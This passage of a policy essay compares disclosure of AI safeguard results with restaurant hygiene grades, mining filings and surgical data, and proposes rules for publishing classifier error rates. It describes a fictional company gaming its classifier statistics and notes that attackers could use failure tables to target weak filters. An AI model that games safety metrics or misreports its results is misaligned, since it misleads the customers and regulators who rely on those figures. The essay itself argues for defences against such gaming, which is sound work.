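In *Full Disclosure* (2007), the transparency scholars Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil made restaurant grades their model of good disclosure. According to Ho and colleagues, they valued the grades for being simple and for reaching customers as they choose where to eat. They relied entirely on the Los Angeles evidence when discussing the grades, so the claim about health is now much weaker. But the revenue figures and the mining study still suggest that it matters whether readers can easily find and use the information.

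Readers first have to understand the information. Anyone can understand a C grade in a restaurant window, but outsiders had to piece together a mining company's record from separate entries for each mine. The measure also has to be stable enough to be informative. Ho and colleagues cite research on school grades, which affected house prices less over time because the grades varied so much by chance.

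Published results on AI safeguards are mostly harder to understand than a restaurant hygiene grade. Each company tests its classifiers on its own questions, so a classifier that scores 97% at one company may be worse than one that scores 95% at another. FAR.AI's estimate of how much an attacker would have to spend is closer to a hygiene grade, because it applies one measure to several models. A business customer could use it without knowing what a classifier is. Transparency indices are also simple, but they mainly measure how much a company discloses.

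Understanding safety information is of little use to readers who can't act on it or have no reason to. Diners protect themselves by avoiding a dirty restaurant, but most AI customers gain little from a better bioweapons filter. The mining study is encouraging because investors reacted even though the people in danger were miners. However, a mine with a dangerous fault may have to close, which costs its owners money, while a weak bioweapons filter may cost an AI company nothing until someone misuses the model. Regulators and large customers are therefore more likely than ordinary users to act on published results about catastrophic risks.

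The business also has to notice how readers react. A restaurant owner can see sales fall after a bad grade, and a mining executive can watch the share price on the day of a filing. AI companies can see readers' reactions much less clearly in their sales, but large customers could help by telling a company which published result led them to reject its bid.

The measure must also be hard to game. Besides the cluster of scores at 90 in Los Angeles, the Transparency Policy Project cites research by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. An AI company that runs its own tests can game the results more easily than a restaurant, which is graded by an outside inspector.

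Larkfield, the fictional company whose classifier catches 97% of harmful answers, could lower its blocking threshold and advertise that it catches 99%. Only its customers would discover that it now blocked 8% of harmless answers instead of 2%. Larkfield could also copy the surgeon and leave difficult cases out of its results, such as answers from the older service where the classifier doesn't run. A useful rule would therefore require companies to publish both error rates and list every service the figures cover. Outside testers should choose the questions and change them regularly, since a company could train its classifier on a fixed set.

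### Results and methods

Hygiene grades, mining violations and surgical death rates are results, whereas a safety architecture is a method. A hygiene grade, for example, shows how clean a kitchen was on the day of the inspection, not how the staff clean it. These cases are therefore evidence about the fourth of the five levels of detail, which covers how well a safeguard performs and where it fails. They are not evidence about whether a company should publish how it built its classifier.

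Publishing a method would have to improve safety differently, through engineers who copy it and experts who find faults in it. Christensen and colleagues measured whether mines became safer, but not whether mine owners learned better techniques from each other. Even if investor pressure made every mine safer, publishing a classifier's design might still have no effect, since few investors could tell whether the design was any good.

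The mining study suggests that a company can increase the effect of disclosure without disclosing more. AI companies already publish some failure rates deep inside long system cards. They could put these rates on the first page, in a shared format, without telling attackers who read system cards anything new.

Publishing new results is less clearly safe. An attacker can use a table of failure rates to choose the model with the weakest filter. The FBI had a similar worry about the worst-case data from chemical plants. Hygiene grades don't carry this risk, because the hazard is bacteria rather than a person who could use the information. A company with a poor result could reduce the risk by strengthening its filter before publishing, which the disclosure is also meant to encourage.

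Researchers would find it very difficult to show that a disclosure rule for AI companies had prevented a catastrophe. Los Angeles had between 309 and 431 food-related hospital admissions a year in Jin and Leslie's data, too few to settle whether restaurant hygiene grading worked. Attacks with biological weapons are far rarer, so researchers would have to measure something else, such as the hours experts need to get past each company's filters before and after the rule takes effect.

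They would also need a comparison group. The mining law provided one because it exempted owners that didn't file with the SEC. SB 53 exempts smaller developers from its main duties, but few of them are likely to have models as capable as the large companies'. If the large companies' filters improved and the small companies' didn't, the law might be the reason, or the large companies might have had more dangerous models to protect.
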